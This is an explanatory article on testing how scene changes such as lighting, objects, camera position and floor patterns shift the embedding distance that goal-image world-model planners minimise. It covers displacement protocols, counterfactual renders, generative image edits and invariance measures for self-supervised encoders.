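# How to test which scene changes move the distance to a goal image

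## How a goal image becomes a distance that a planner minimises

Goal-image planning specifies a task for a robot or simulated agent with a picture of the finished job, so nobody has to write a reward formula. A neural network, the encoder, turns the picture into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, and does the same for the camera's current view. A planner then searches for actions that should bring the current view's embedding close to the goal's. The gap between the two embeddings is the goal distance, and in the simplest systems the planner ranks possible actions by this distance alone.

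The method works only if the goal distance shrinks as the task nears completion, which isn't guaranteed. The encoder was trained on videos, photographs or recordings of robots, usually before anyone had chosen the task, so its embeddings may change a lot with the lighting but barely change when something important to the task does.

Suppose a robot arm clears a table beside a seated person, and its owner has given it a goal image, a photograph of the empty table under the ceiling light. While the arm works, the lights may dim, a mug may appear, or the person's hand may enter the arm's path. Each event changes the camera image, so each may change the goal distance. The owner would want to know by how much before switching the robot on.

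### The planning loop

Planning needs one more part besides the encoder. A second network, the predictor, takes an embedding and an action and forecasts the embedding that would come next. Encoder and predictor together make up a latent world model ("latent" because the forecasts are embeddings and not pictures). Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, set out the loop that most such systems share:

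1. The encoder embeds the current camera image and the goal image.
2. The planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences at random.
3. For each candidate, the predictor starts from the current embedding and forecasts, action by action, the embeddings that would follow.
4. The planner scores each candidate by the distance between its last forecast embedding and the goal embedding.
5. The planner keeps the candidates with the lowest scores, draws a new batch that resembles them, and repeats the forecasting and scoring for a fixed number of rounds.
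6. The robot carries out the first action or actions of the resulting plan, takes a new picture, and the loop starts again.

Replanning from a new image corrects for forecast errors. In the *DINO-WM* experiments, it raised the success rate from 74% to 96% on a simulated task of steering through a door in a wall, and from 80% to 98% in a simulated maze.

The search usually uses the cross-entropy method. The planner keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over action sequences, initially wide and centred on zero. It samples sequences from the distribution, scores them, and refits the centre and width to the best few, so that the distribution narrows around plans with a low distance to the goal. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) sample 300 sequences per round, keep the best 30, and run up to 30 rounds, so the planner computes the goal distance up to 9,000 times before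 the agent moves. They also warn that the method can settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. A search this thorough is good at finding outcomes with a low distance, whether or not a person would call them successful.

Only the last forecast embedding enters the score. A plan that sweeps the arm through the space where the seated person's hand is and ends with an empty table can therefore score as well as one that goes around the hand, unless the predictor forecasts that a collision would leave the final view further from the goal. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form of the cost that could include the intermediate forecasts, but its experiments use only the last one. Planning one step at a time reduces this problem because the forecast for each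 step is then scored.

### Three systems and their costs

Three systems recur in the research on this kind of planning, and they measure the goal distance differently.

DINO-WM uses DINOv2 as its encoder, an image network that other researchers trained on a very large collection of photographs. Zhou and colleagues freeze it, meaning they never adjust it for the task. DINOv2 divides an image into a grid of 14 × 14 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, about 75,000 numbers in all. The distance that the planner minimises is the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast's numbers and the goal's. Averaging the squared differences instead gives the same ranking of plans.

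LeWorldModel trains a small encoder and its predictor together, on recordings from the environment where the agent will act. Each image becomes a single vector of 192 numbers. The cost is the squared Euclidean distance,

C = ‖ẑ − g‖²,

where ẑ is the last forecast embedding and g the embedding of the goal image. This is the same arithmetic as in DINO-WM, applied to a far shorter list in which no entry belongs to any particular place in the image. Training an encoder this way carries a risk called collapse. If the encoder gives every image the same vector, the predictor's forecasts are always right and the goal distance is always zero. Maes and colleagues prevent it with a second training term that spreads the vectors out.

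In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe how they built Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze it and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The encoder turns an image into a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, or about 360,000 in total. The planner minimises the L1 distance to the goal image's grid, adding up the absolute differences without squaring them.

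Squaring matters more than it may seem to. Suppose, with invented figures, that each patch of a 14 × 14 grid held only one number, that dimming the lights shifted all 196 patches by 0.2, and that a hand on the table shifted 6 patches by 1. In absolute differences the dimming adds up to 39.2 and the hand to 6. Squared, the dimming comes to 7.84 and the hand is still 6. An L1 cost gives more weight to small shifts spread over the whole image, and a squared cost gives more to large shifts in a few places. (Real patches are less tidy, because the encoder mixes information from the whole image into each of them.)

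Terver and colleagues compared both distances across several planners and found that L2 (Euclidean) distance gave consistently better planning than L1. However, they trained their own predictors with a squared-error loss, which may have favoured L2. Their planning objective can also include a second term, the distance between the robot's predicted joint state and its joint state at the goal, multiplied by a user-set weight. When that weight is zero, the planner minimises only the distance between image embeddings.

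It is also unclear whether a grid is better than a single vector. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the patch grid with DINOv2's one-vector summary of the image, success at Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into a given position, fell from 90% to 44%. They suspect that the summary loses spatial detail. Yet Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel beats DINO-WM at the same task with a single vector of 192 numbers. What the encoder learned to represent seems to matter more than how many numbers it uses, and the cost formula does not show what it learned.

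### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms

DINO-WM and LeWorldModel ran in simulation, but Assran and colleagues ran their planner on physical Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training recordings. Each arm used one ordinary colour camera, which the researchers moved by hand until they found a position that worked well. They ran ten trials of each task in each laboratory, varying conditions such as the object's position and the arm's starting pose. They compared the planner with Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations and can also take a goal image.

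| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, average | Octo, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 70% | 60% | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 30% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 90% | 60% | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 80% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 80% | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 80% | 50% | 65% | 10% |

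For picking and placing, one picture of the end result was not enough, so the researchers added two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. The planner worked towards each picture in turn, on a fixed schedule of 4, 10 and 4 steps. It planned one action at a time and took 16 seconds to compute each one. Each laboratory's figure comes from ten trials, so the percentages are rough. It is odd, for instance, that the arm succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it alone.

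In the same experiments, the researchers plotted the goal distance for one reaching task against a range of possible arm movements. The goal distance was lowest for a movement of about 0.05 units along one axis, which was in the right direction but only about half the correct movement of 0.1 units. The surface around this lowest point was fairly smooth, which makes the search easier, and replanning after every action gives the arm further chances to complete the movement.

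These results show that an embedding distance can steer a real arm through short tasks with a cup or a box. But the table-clearing robot's owner can't learn from them what else in the room moved the distance, because a success rate measures only whether the arm finished.

### Displacement, invariance and equivariance

The displacement caused by a single specified change to the scene, such as dimming the lights, is ‖z′ − z‖, the distance between the scene's embedding before the change, z, and its embedding after the change, z′.

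An encoder is invariant to a scene change if the embedding stays the same, and equivariant to it if the embedding moves in a consistent, predictable way. With an encoder equivariant to mug position, for example, sliding a mug ten centimetres to the left would shift the embedding according to the same rule wherever the mug started and whatever else was on the table. Invariance to lighting would suit the table-clearing robot well, but invariance to the mug's position would leave the planner unable to distinguish a plan that removes the mug from one that leaves it there.

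For an L1 or Euclidean distance, the goal distance can't change by more than the embedding's displacement, so a tiny displacement means a tiny change in goal distance. But an embedding can also move a long way and end up exactly as far from the goal as before.

Even a real change in the goal distance may do no harm, since the planner only compares candidates with one another. Suppose that dimming the lights adds the same vector n to every forecast embedding, and let a be the gap between one candidate's forecast and the goal before the dimming. The squared distance then goes from ‖a‖² to

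‖a‖² + 2a·n + ‖n‖².

The middle term can change the order of the candidates, but the last term cannot because it is the same for all of them. If the dimming pushes the embedding at right angles to the differences between candidates, the middle term is also the same for all of them. Otherwise it favours some candidates, and two of them swap places when it favours the one behind by more than the gap between them. A dimmer room might therefore make every plan look worse by the same amount, which is harmless, or make the wrong plan look best.

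### The two errors

A nuisance change is one that the person setting the goal would want ignored. A task-relevant change is one that the same person would say moves the scene closer to success or further from it. An audit of a goal distance checks whether the distance responds to nuisance changes or fails to respond properly to task-relevant ones.

The distance to the goal image can change even when nothing relevant to the task has changed. If the lights dim, for example, a good plan can score worse than one that knocks over a glass. Researchers can test for this in simulation by changing only the scene's appearance and checking whether the planner still succeeds.

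The distance can also fail to change when it should. Terver and colleagues describe a mild case in a simulated reaching task, where an arm that planned from vision alone got close to its target and then wavered back and forth. They attribute this to the embedding, in which small physical movements near the goal changed the distance too little for the planner to rank them. Planners that also used the robot's joint readings did better, but no such readings exist for another person's hand.

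Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that the distance may not reflect the hand even if the encoder has captured it. A small model trained to read an object's position out of an embedding may do so accurately even when the position barely affects the distance, because the model can amplify a faint signal, while the planner's formula uses the embedding values without rescaling them. Preventing collapse does not fix this, because the embeddings can be well spread out but mostly along directions that have little to do with the task.

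### Who decides what ought to matter

A test can measure how far adding a mug moves the embedding, but not whether that is too far. That depends on which parts of the scene matter to the task, and the goal photograph doesn't specify them. If an earlier guest left the mug on the table, it needs clearing, so the distance should rise. If the mug is on a shelf in the background, it should not affect the distance. If someone seated at the table is still drinking from it, the owner probably wants the robot to leave it alone, which a photograph of an empty table cannot show. Lighting usually seems irrelevant, but it matters if the goal is to prepare the room for a film.

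So a person has to list the variables that count before any test begins. Hu and colleagues choose them for each simulated task, such as an object's position and orientation, before they check whether the distance follows them. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a software platform with a catalogue of visual, geometric and physical factors that a tester can alter in a simulated scene. Its sample script evaluates a planner on Push-T with a random background colour and a random pusher size. It is easy to decide whether background colour should count, but harder to decide for the pusher's size, which may be irrelevant to the goal and still change how the block moves.

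The list also has to specify the direction in which the distance should move. The owner's photograph shows no hand, so if the encoder registers hands, the distance will probably be greater whenever one is in view. This doesn't ensure caution, because the planner looks for actions that reduce the distance, and pushing the hand out of the picture would do that as well as waiting for the person to withdraw it. Such a system would pass if the entry were only "the hand should matter". The entry has to specify that a plan which brings the arm close to the hand should score worse than one which keeps away. Someone has to think of this entry, because tests that change only lights and mugs won't reveal the need for it.

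## Changing one thing in the scene and measuring the shift

Once the owner of the table-clearing robot has listed what should and shouldn't count, the most direct test is to change one item on the list, leave the rest of the scene alone, and measure how far the embedding moves.

### The protocol

1. Choose scenes like those in which the robot will work, ideally hundreds or thousands of them.
2. For each scene, make a second image in which exactly one factor differs. In a simulator, this second image is a counterfactual render: the software restores the saved state of the scene, changes one variable and draws the picture again.
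3. Run both images through the encoder.
4. Record the displacement, the distance between the two embeddings.
5. Divide it by a yardstick, such as the median distance between unrelated scenes, to get the relative displacement.
6. Go through the same steps with nothing changed. Any displacement that remains is the noise floor, which comes from the way of making the images and not from the scene.
7. Report the spread across scenes as well as the average.

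A displacement of 5 could be large for one encoder and small for another, because encoders differ in how many numbers they produce and how large those numbers are. The median distance between unrelated scenes provides a yardstick, but it depends on which scenes the tester collected. Recordings from twenty kitchens will probably lie further apart than recordings from one, so the same dimmed lamp would look less important beside them. A stricter yardstick is the displacement from the smallest change that separates success from failure, such as sliding a mug from just inside a marked area to just outside it. If dimming the lamp moves the embedding further than that, the lamp may have more effect on the planner than whether the job is finished.

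The test should also use the same distance measure as the planner. For example, cosine distance ignores vector length, so it is zero for two embeddings that differ only in length, but the squared distance that a planner might minimise is greater than zero.

The noise floor is easy to forget in a simulator because two renders of the same state may match exactly. It matters when you compare an image from an old recording with a new render, since different software versions may draw the same scene differently. On a real robot, even two photographs taken a second apart differ because of sensor noise and automatic exposure.

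The spread across scenes matters because an average can hide the scenes where the shift is large. Dimming the lamp might barely move the embedding when the table is matt but move it a long way when the table is glossy, and a small average shift doesn't help a robot that works at the glossy table.

Software can now do much of the rendering. In *stable-envs-v1*, BuGhanem, Capuano and colleagues (2026) describe a library of 80 simulated environments that can save and restore the complete state of a scene and change its appearance without changing the physics. They checked their versions against the originals by rendering the same states in both and comparing the images pixel by pixel. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the mean squared error was zero or nearly zero for Push-T and about 2 for Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm.

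These tests cover only the changes that somebody thought to try. Optimised pixel changes too faint for a person to see can also move embeddings, so the distance may shift more than these tests show.

### From displacement to the planner's choice

The effect of a displacement on the goal distance depends on its direction. Suppose the embedding starts 15 units from the goal, a squared distance of 225, and dimming the lamp moves it by 2 units. The squared distance rises to 289 if the embedding moves directly away from the goal, falls to 169 if it moves directly towards the goal, and rises only to 229 if it moves sideways. The size of the displacement is the same in all three cases, so a tester should also record the goal distance before and after the change.

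Even that isn't enough, because a change misleads the planner only if it reorders the candidates. Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the goal is at (0, 0). The planner has forecast two outcomes, A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 2). Their squared distances to the goal are 1 and 4, so it chooses A. Dimming the lamp then shifts both forecasts by (2, −1). A moves to (3, −1), where its squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10, and B moves to (2, 1), where its squared distance is 4 + 1 = 5. The planner now chooses B, although neither plan has become better or worse at clearing the table.

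An offset in the opposite direction has the opposite effect:

| Candidate | Cost before | Cost after offset (2, −1) | Cost after offset (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| B = (0, 2) | 4 | 5 | 13 |

Both offsets have the same length, about 2.2, so a test that recorded only displacement would score them equally. One makes the planner choose the wrong plan, and the other widens A's lead from 3 to 11.

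The example assumes that dimming shifts every forecast by the same amount. In a real system, the predictor starts from the embedding of the dimmed view and may preserve, damp or amplify the lighting's effect, possibly differently for different actions. To detect this, a tester has to run the predictor as well as the encoder. The tester can fix a set of candidate action sequences, score them all from the original image and again from the changed one, and count how often a different candidate ranks first. In a simulator, the tester can then carry out both top-ranked sequences and check whether the new one leaves the table in a worse state.

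It also matters whether the change affects one image or both. The offset in the example was harmful because it moved the forecasts but not the goal. If the owner had also taken the goal photograph under the dim lamp, and the goal had moved by the same (2, −1), the gaps would again be (1, 0) and (0, 2) and the costs 1 and 4. In practice the two offsets are unlikely to match exactly, since dim light may affect the embedding of a cluttered table differently from that of an empty one.

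A tester should try three versions of each change. Altering only the current view simulates lights that dim after the owner has taken the goal photograph. Altering only the goal image simulates a photograph from another day, and altering both simulates a change that appears in every picture, such as a new tablecloth. If an encoder fails when only one image changes but passes when both do, the owner can easily fix the problem by taking a new goal photograph whenever the conditions change.

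### The block and the agent in Push-T

In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) applied much of this protocol to LeWorldModel on Push-T. The scene is a plain two-dimensional drawing, 224 pixels wide, in which a round agent must push a T-shaped block to within about 9 pixels and 20 degrees of its target. They re-rendered each of 4,000 scenes with one variable changed: the agent's position, the block's position or the block's angle. They compared the resulting shifts with the median distance between unrelated scenes, which was 19.7.

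Moving the block by one pixel displaced the embedding by 0.82 on average, or about 4.2% of the yardstick. Moving the agent by one pixel displaced it by 0.28, or about 1.4%. The embedding is thus about three times as sensitive to the block as to the agent that pushes it, as it should be, since the task is about the block.

Sensitivity falls as the movement gets larger. If displacement kept growing by 0.82 per pixel, it would reach 67% of the yardstick at 16 pixels and 133% at 32, but Bhosikar and colleagues measured 59% and 88%. Near the target, the distance separates good placements from slightly worse ones. Once the block is more than about 32 pixels away, a seventh of the image's width, the distance can't grow much further, and it may be almost the same for a bad placement as for a much worse one. Bhosikar and colleagues think this flattening mostly explains the weak correlation, 0.13,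 that Hu and colleagues found between embedding distance and the true state of the scene. A test that uses only one size of change would miss the flattening.

A second experiment, the swap test, started with two different scenes. The researchers copied one factor from the second scene into the first, re-rendered the first scene, and measured how much of the squared distance between the original two scenes this change reproduced.

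| What they copied | Share of the squared distance reproduced |
|---|---|
| Block position and angle | 99% |
| Block position only | 90% |
| Block angle only | 61% |
| Agent position only | 44% |

The shares for the block's pose (its position and angle together) and the agent's position add up to 143%. The separate shares for the block's position and angle add up to 151%, although copying both at once gives 99%. Bhosikar and colleagues don't explain why these totals are too high, but their other measurements suggest a reason.

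Shares of squared distance add up to 100% only under special conditions. If one change moves the embedding by a vector u and another moves it by v, and the two together move it by u + v, then

‖u + v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2u·v.

The two separate squared distances sum to the joint one only when u and v are perpendicular, which makes the last term zero. For tiny movements of the block and the agent within one scene, Bhosikar and colleagues found that the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a median cosine between 0.12 and 0.21 in size (0 is exactly perpendicular).

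In a typical pair of scenes, however, swapping the block position moves the block about 51 pixels, well into the range where further displacement adds little to the embedding distance. If an encoder put every combination of position and angle at the same distance from every other combination, copying the position alone, the angle alone, or both would each reproduce 100% of the squared distance. LeWorldModel seems to be partway to this extreme, with one large change moving the embedding most of the way to the distance between unrelated scenes and a second adding little.

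The factors also share much of the embedding. It takes 52 of the roughly 101 active dimensions to capture 90% of the response to block position, and those 52 also capture 60% of the response to the agent. The block's encoding is also curved, so the direction in which the embedding moves changes as the block moves, and over long distances the combined displacement no longer equals u + v.

So each factor's share depends on the order of the changes, and a tester cannot treat the shares as parts of a whole. Two Push-T scenes visibly differ only in the block's pose and the agent's position, so copying both completes the swap. Copying the block's pose reproduces 99% of the shift if it goes first and adds 56% if it goes last. Copying the agent's position reproduces 44% if it goes first and adds 1% if it goes last. Reporting only the figures for going first would make the agent look important, and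 reporting only the figures for going last would make it look irrelevant. A tester can avoid both mistakes by reporting both figures for each factor.

The results are encouraging for Push-T but leave a large gap, because Bhosikar and colleagues varied only the objects that take part in the task. A Push-T drawing has no lamps, shadows or people, so the measurements can't show how much a change in appearance would affect LeWorldModel's distance to the goal image compared with moving the block.

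### A floor pattern that outweighed the arm

The same researchers made such a comparison by accident. They needed test images for Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves above a checkerboard floor, and they generated them with their own copy of the simulator. This copy drew the arm in exactly the same position as in the recordings used to train LeWorldModel and changed only the checkerboard, which was shifted slightly.

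They then measured the noise floor in four environments by comparing 50 recorded goal images in each with fresh renders of the same states. In three of the four, including Push-T, the median squared distance was at most 0.34, against more than 200 for a real change in the position of the task's block, agent or cube. In Reacher, the shifted floor in the scene moved the embedding by 223 squared units. A real arm movement of 0.4 radians (23 degrees), eight times the error that the task allows, moved it by only 193.

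The shifted floor also made planning less successful. With the recorded images, the planner succeeded in 56% of episodes. When Bhosikar and colleagues substituted the new renders, with the arm still in the correct position, success fell to 27% when they replaced the goal image and to 30% when they replaced the camera images, over 150 episodes.

If the researchers had moved the arm in their own renders and compared the results with recorded images, they would have mostly measured the effect of the floor and attributed the failures to the arm. Comparing two images from the same renderer avoids this problem. Even the small gap in Push-T could mislead, because a squared distance of 0.34 is a displacement of about 0.58, roughly twice the effect of moving the agent by one pixel.

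The accident also exposed a fault in the encoder. Shifting the squares on the floor changed the goal distance more than a large movement of the arm did, even though the squares' position is irrelevant to the arm's goal. This is probably because the floor never moved in the training recordings, so the encoder had no pressure to ignore its position. A kitchen robot whose training videos all show the same tablecloth could have the same problem.

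Comparing pixels won't reliably reveal a fault like this, because it doesn't show how the encoder responds to the differences. BuGhanem and colleagues also trained LeWorldModel separately with the original simulators and with their own versions. On Reacher, success was 80.0% with the original and 79.3% with theirs. That is reassuring about their software, but each model planned with images from the same simulator it was trained on, so the results don't show the effect of the mismatch that halved success for Bhosikar and colleagues.

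### Moving the camera

If someone takes the goal photograph after moving the camera, the move changes both the current view and the goal image. Assran and colleagues tested this for V-JEPA 2-AC on a real robot arm and found that the two effects do not cancel.

The researchers placed the camera at a series of angles around the table, from roughly 35 to 85 degrees, where 0 degrees is at the robot's base and 90 degrees is to its left. At each position, the arm made random horizontal movements while the camera recorded 201 frames, which gave 200 pairs of neighbouring frames. For each pair, they treated the second frame as the goal and computed the single action from the first frame that minimised the goal distance. Since they knew how the arm had moved, they could compare the inferred movement with the real one.

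Let the matrix A hold the 200 inferred movements and B the 200 real ones, with two numbers for each movement. The researchers looked for the 2 × 2 matrix W that brings AW as close as possible to B. If the planner had inferred every movement correctly, W would leave the movements unchanged. Instead, W was close to a rotation combined with a change of scale, so the planner was making much the same error each time, turning the movements by a roughly fixed angle and changing their size by a similar factor.

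That angle depended almost linearly on the camera's position. Assran and colleagues report a mean error of roughly 1.6 cm for real movements of roughly 5 cm. They explain that V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer the direction of the robot's axes from the picture alone, and that the robot's base, which would show this, is often out of view.

The arm can still get closer to its goal when the map is rotated. If the error were 30 degrees (an invented figure), a 5 cm step would move the arm about 4.3 cm towards a distant goal and 2.5 cm to the side, and the planner would try again from the new picture. In the reaching tasks, the arm got within 4 cm of its goal after a series of imperfect steps.

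This test measures the planner's choice of action, so it is closer to the robot's behaviour than displacement is. Moving the camera will shift the embeddings of both images, but their displacement alone wouldn't show whether the map had rotated. However, the test can't separate how much of the error comes from the encoder and how much from the predictor, because the inferred action depends on both.

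Assran and colleagues also suggest a remedy, though they did not use it in their own experiments. Because the error is mostly a rotation, the robot could make some random movements after each change of camera position, estimate W from them, and use W to correct every later action.

### Test images from generative models

A real kitchen can't be reset to a saved state. The owner can fix the camera in place, photograph the table, switch off a lamp and photograph it again. This is probably the best test available for lamps and mugs, but it is slow for hundreds of scenes and impractical for changes such as new wallpaper. A generative image editor, a model that alters a photograph according to a written instruction, can produce test images more quickly.

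Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Predictive Red Teaming* on two policies for a robot that grasps objects on a table. The policies are networks that turn camera images into actions. The researchers used Google's Imagen 3 to edit real camera images in twelve ways: red, green or blue light; a red, green or blue background; one of four added objects; a person close to the table; and a table of a different height. Imagen 3 produced four versions of each image. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then chose the version that best matched the instruction or rejected all four.

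For each change, they measured how far each of 100 edited images lay from the most similar ordinary images in the policy's embedding. They flagged an image as abnormal if this distance exceeded a cutoff. Each policy succeeded about 65% of the time under ordinary conditions, so they set the cutoff to flag about 35% of ordinary images. They used the share of unflagged edited images as their forecast of the success rate under each change.

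Then they made the same twelve changes in the real laboratory and ran more than 500 trials. The forecasts were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The predicted and real rankings of the changes, from most to least harmful, also agreed well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 (1 would mean the same order). Some real effects were hard to guess in advance. For one policy, changing the table's height cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference to how often the robot grasped the object.

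To see how much the editing itself mattered, the researchers repeated the forecasts with real photographs of the changed scenes. The rank correlations were 0.6 and 0.8, and the average errors were 20 and 21 points. The edited images did about as well as real ones, but the comparison is noisy because only about 20 real photographs were available for each change.

These results concern policies that have no goal image. Majumdar and colleagues also compared each edited image with its nearest ordinary neighbours rather than measuring its displacement from its own original. If a change of background moved one ordinary scene's embedding to where another's would be, they would find a close neighbour and see nothing abnormal, but a goal-image planner could mistake the first scene for the second. An audit of a goal distance should compare each edited photograph with its original, and both with the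 goal.

The test also needs a check that the edit changed only what it was meant to. If the editor adds a mug and also recolours the wall, the displacement results from both changes. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that edits often alter unrelated attributes or large parts of the background, and that success can depend on the wording of the instruction. In one of its examples, "old" fails where "aged" works, and in another the reverse happens.

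Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, automated a check for this while testing whether vision-language models give consistent explanations of what they see. Their software works through the following steps:

1. It finds the object that the edit should change and marks its outline, with a small margin.
2. It lines the edited image up with the original, so that a slight overall shift doesn't count as a change.
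3. It labels each pixel as changed or unchanged, according to differences in colour, edges and local structure.
4. It accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline have changed and fewer than 30% of those outside.

A failed edit gets one more attempt, which rescues about a fifth of the failures, and the researchers discard the rest.

The 30% limit looks too generous for a goal distance. A faint change across a third of the background could add more to the distance than the mug does, particularly with an L1 distance like V-JEPA 2-AC's. A tester could lower the limit, or take only the pixels inside the outline from the edited image and keep the original photograph everywhere else. The second method guarantees an unchanged background, but it may leave a visible seam and cut off the mug's shadow. Discarding failed edits also limits the test to changes that the editor can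 make easily.

None of this helps with lighting, where the edit is supposed to change the whole image and leaves no area outside it to inspect. It helps a little to measure a noise floor by asking the editor to reproduce the photograph unchanged and recording how far the embedding moves anyway. The tester can then attribute a shift to dimming the lamp only if it is clearly larger than that noise floor.

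Edits are also harder to keep consistent when a robot has several cameras. Majumdar and colleagues edited the overhead and wrist images separately, and the added object's shape was not consistent across the two views. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a system that edits an image of a real scene and generates matching views for the other cameras. The video model Veo then simulates what happens as the robot acts. The team compared the system's forecasts with more than 1,600 real-world trials of eight policy versions on five tasks, and reports that the system accurately predicted the versions' relative performance. Both teams forecast policy success and did not measure distances to a goal image.

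Lighting is still the main weakness of edited photographs. Majumdar and colleagues found that their edits changed the colour of the light but not the objects' shadows, whereas a real lighting change alters both. An embedding that barely moves when the lamp is dimmed in an edited photograph may still move when the real lamp is dimmed. The owner can test the real change with only a tripod and the light switch.

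## Measuring invariance and equivariance in self-supervised encoders

The owner's tripod test shows how one encoder responds to one lamp. Computer vision researchers have run broader tests, with thousands of pictures and many kinds of change. Much of this work concerns self-supervised encoders, which learn from unlabelled images. The researchers mostly wanted to know which encoders suit tasks such as recognising objects, so a tester has to work out what their scores imply for a goal distance.

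### Comparing an image with its changed version

Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, used two measures, cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance. For an embedding z before a change and z′ after it, cosine similarity is

cos(z, z′) = z·z′ / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A similarity of 0.90 is a larger change than it may seem. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2(1 − cos), so a similarity of 0.90 corresponds to a distance of 0.45, nearly a third of the 1.41 between perpendicular vectors.

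Mahalanobis distance compares a shift with how much embeddings normally vary in the same direction. The usual formula is

√((z′ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z′ − z)),

where the covariance matrix Σ records how widely the embeddings of a set of images spread in each direction. Suppose embeddings have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another. Dimming the lamp moves the embedding by 1 along the first axis, and adding a mug moves it by 0.1 along the second. In Mahalanobis distance the lamp's effect is 0.1 and the mug's is 1, but in Euclidean distance the lamp's effect is ten times the mug's. A planner that minimises Euclidean distance would respond mostly to the lamp, however good the encoder looked by the Mahalanobis measure.

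Neither number has a natural zero point for "no invariance at all". Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, added one. They took the cosine distance d (one minus the similarity) between an image and its changed version, and computed

invariance = (b − d) / b,

where b is the distance between an image and the changed version of a different, randomly chosen image. A score of 1 means that the embedding didn't move, and 0 means that it moved as far as if someone had swapped the picture for an unrelated one. This is one minus the relative displacement, measured in cosine distance.

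It makes sense to apply the change to the random image too. Very heavy blur might turn every photograph into nearly the same grey image, whose embedding could lie fairly close to all the originals. If b came from unblurred pairs, the encoder would then look partly invariant to blur. With blurred images in the baseline, the score falls to about 0, as it should, because the grey image could have come from any of the photographs.

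### Counting which units respond

Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, looked at the embedding one entry, or unit, at a time. Their measure works as follows:

1. Give each unit i a threshold, and say that the unit fires when its value passes the threshold. Set the threshold so that the unit's overall firing rate, G(i), is one divided by the number of object categories. With ten categories, each unit fires on 10% of all images.
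2. For each category y, collect sets of images in which one factor varies, such as a mug photographed from many angles. The local firing rate, L_y(i), is the share of these images on which unit i fires.
3. Divide the two rates to get I_y(i) = L_y(i) / G(i).
4. Average this ratio over the best 10 or 25 units and over all categories, and report it as a percentage of the highest possible value.

If a unit fires on 10% of all images but on 80% of the mug images, its ratio is 8 out of a possible 10, or 80%. The threshold excludes units that fire on every image, which would be perfectly invariant but useless.

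The measure suits object recognition better than planning. A classifier can use only the best 10 units, but a goal distance adds up the differences in all of them, about 2,000 in this study's networks. The measure also records only whether a unit fires, so the unit's value can change a great deal above its threshold without affecting the score.

### What contrastive training did and did not teach

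Both studies examined contrastive training, then the leading way to train an encoder without labels. This method makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping, flipping, recolouring or blurring it. The network learns to give the two copies embeddings that are similar to each other and different from those of other photographs.

Purushwalkam and Gupta compared the invariance of two contrastive encoders, MoCo v2 and PIRL, with that of a supervised network trained on labelled photographs. When they counted the best 10 units, MoCo v2 scored 84% for occlusion (part of the object hidden) and the supervised network scored 81%. The supervised network scored higher for viewpoint (90% to 85%) and light direction (95% to 90%). All three networks scored above 99% for light colour. When the researchers counted the best 25 units, MoCo v2's score for light direction fell to 81%, which suggests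 that much of the embedding is less invariant than its best units.

They attribute the result for occlusion to cropping, because a crop often shows only part of an object. They also warn that two crops of a living room may show different objects, such as a couch and a dining table, and training still pulls their embeddings together. By the same logic, one crop of a table-clearing scene might contain a person's hand and another only the table, so training would push the encoder to ignore the hand.

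To separate the effects of the alterations, Ericsson and Gouk trained three copies of MoCo v2 on the same photographs: one with all the usual alterations, one with only crops and flips, and one with only colour changes and blur. They then tested each copy on pairs of real photographs of the same object or scene under different conditions. The table gives some of the average cosine similarities, with an untrained network for comparison.

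| What differs between the photographs | Untrained | All alterations | Crops and flips | Colour and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Direction of the light | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Colour temperature of the light | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Exposure | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Blur | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Invariance learned from artificial alterations carried over to real ones. Training on recoloured copies made the encoder more invariant to real changes in exposure and light colour, and training on crops made it more invariant to changes in viewpoint. Each kind of training also made the encoder less invariant to the changes the other helped with.

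The exception is the direction of the light, for which the encoder trained on colour changes was the least steady of the three trained networks. In these photographs a single spotlight moves around an object in near darkness, so parts of the object disappear into shadow, which Ericsson and Gouk compare to masking them. Crops also remove parts of objects, which may be why they helped. The table-clearing robot's list should therefore have at least two entries for lighting, because an encoder could pass when the ceiling lamp dims and fail when someone switches it off and turns on a lamp in the corner.

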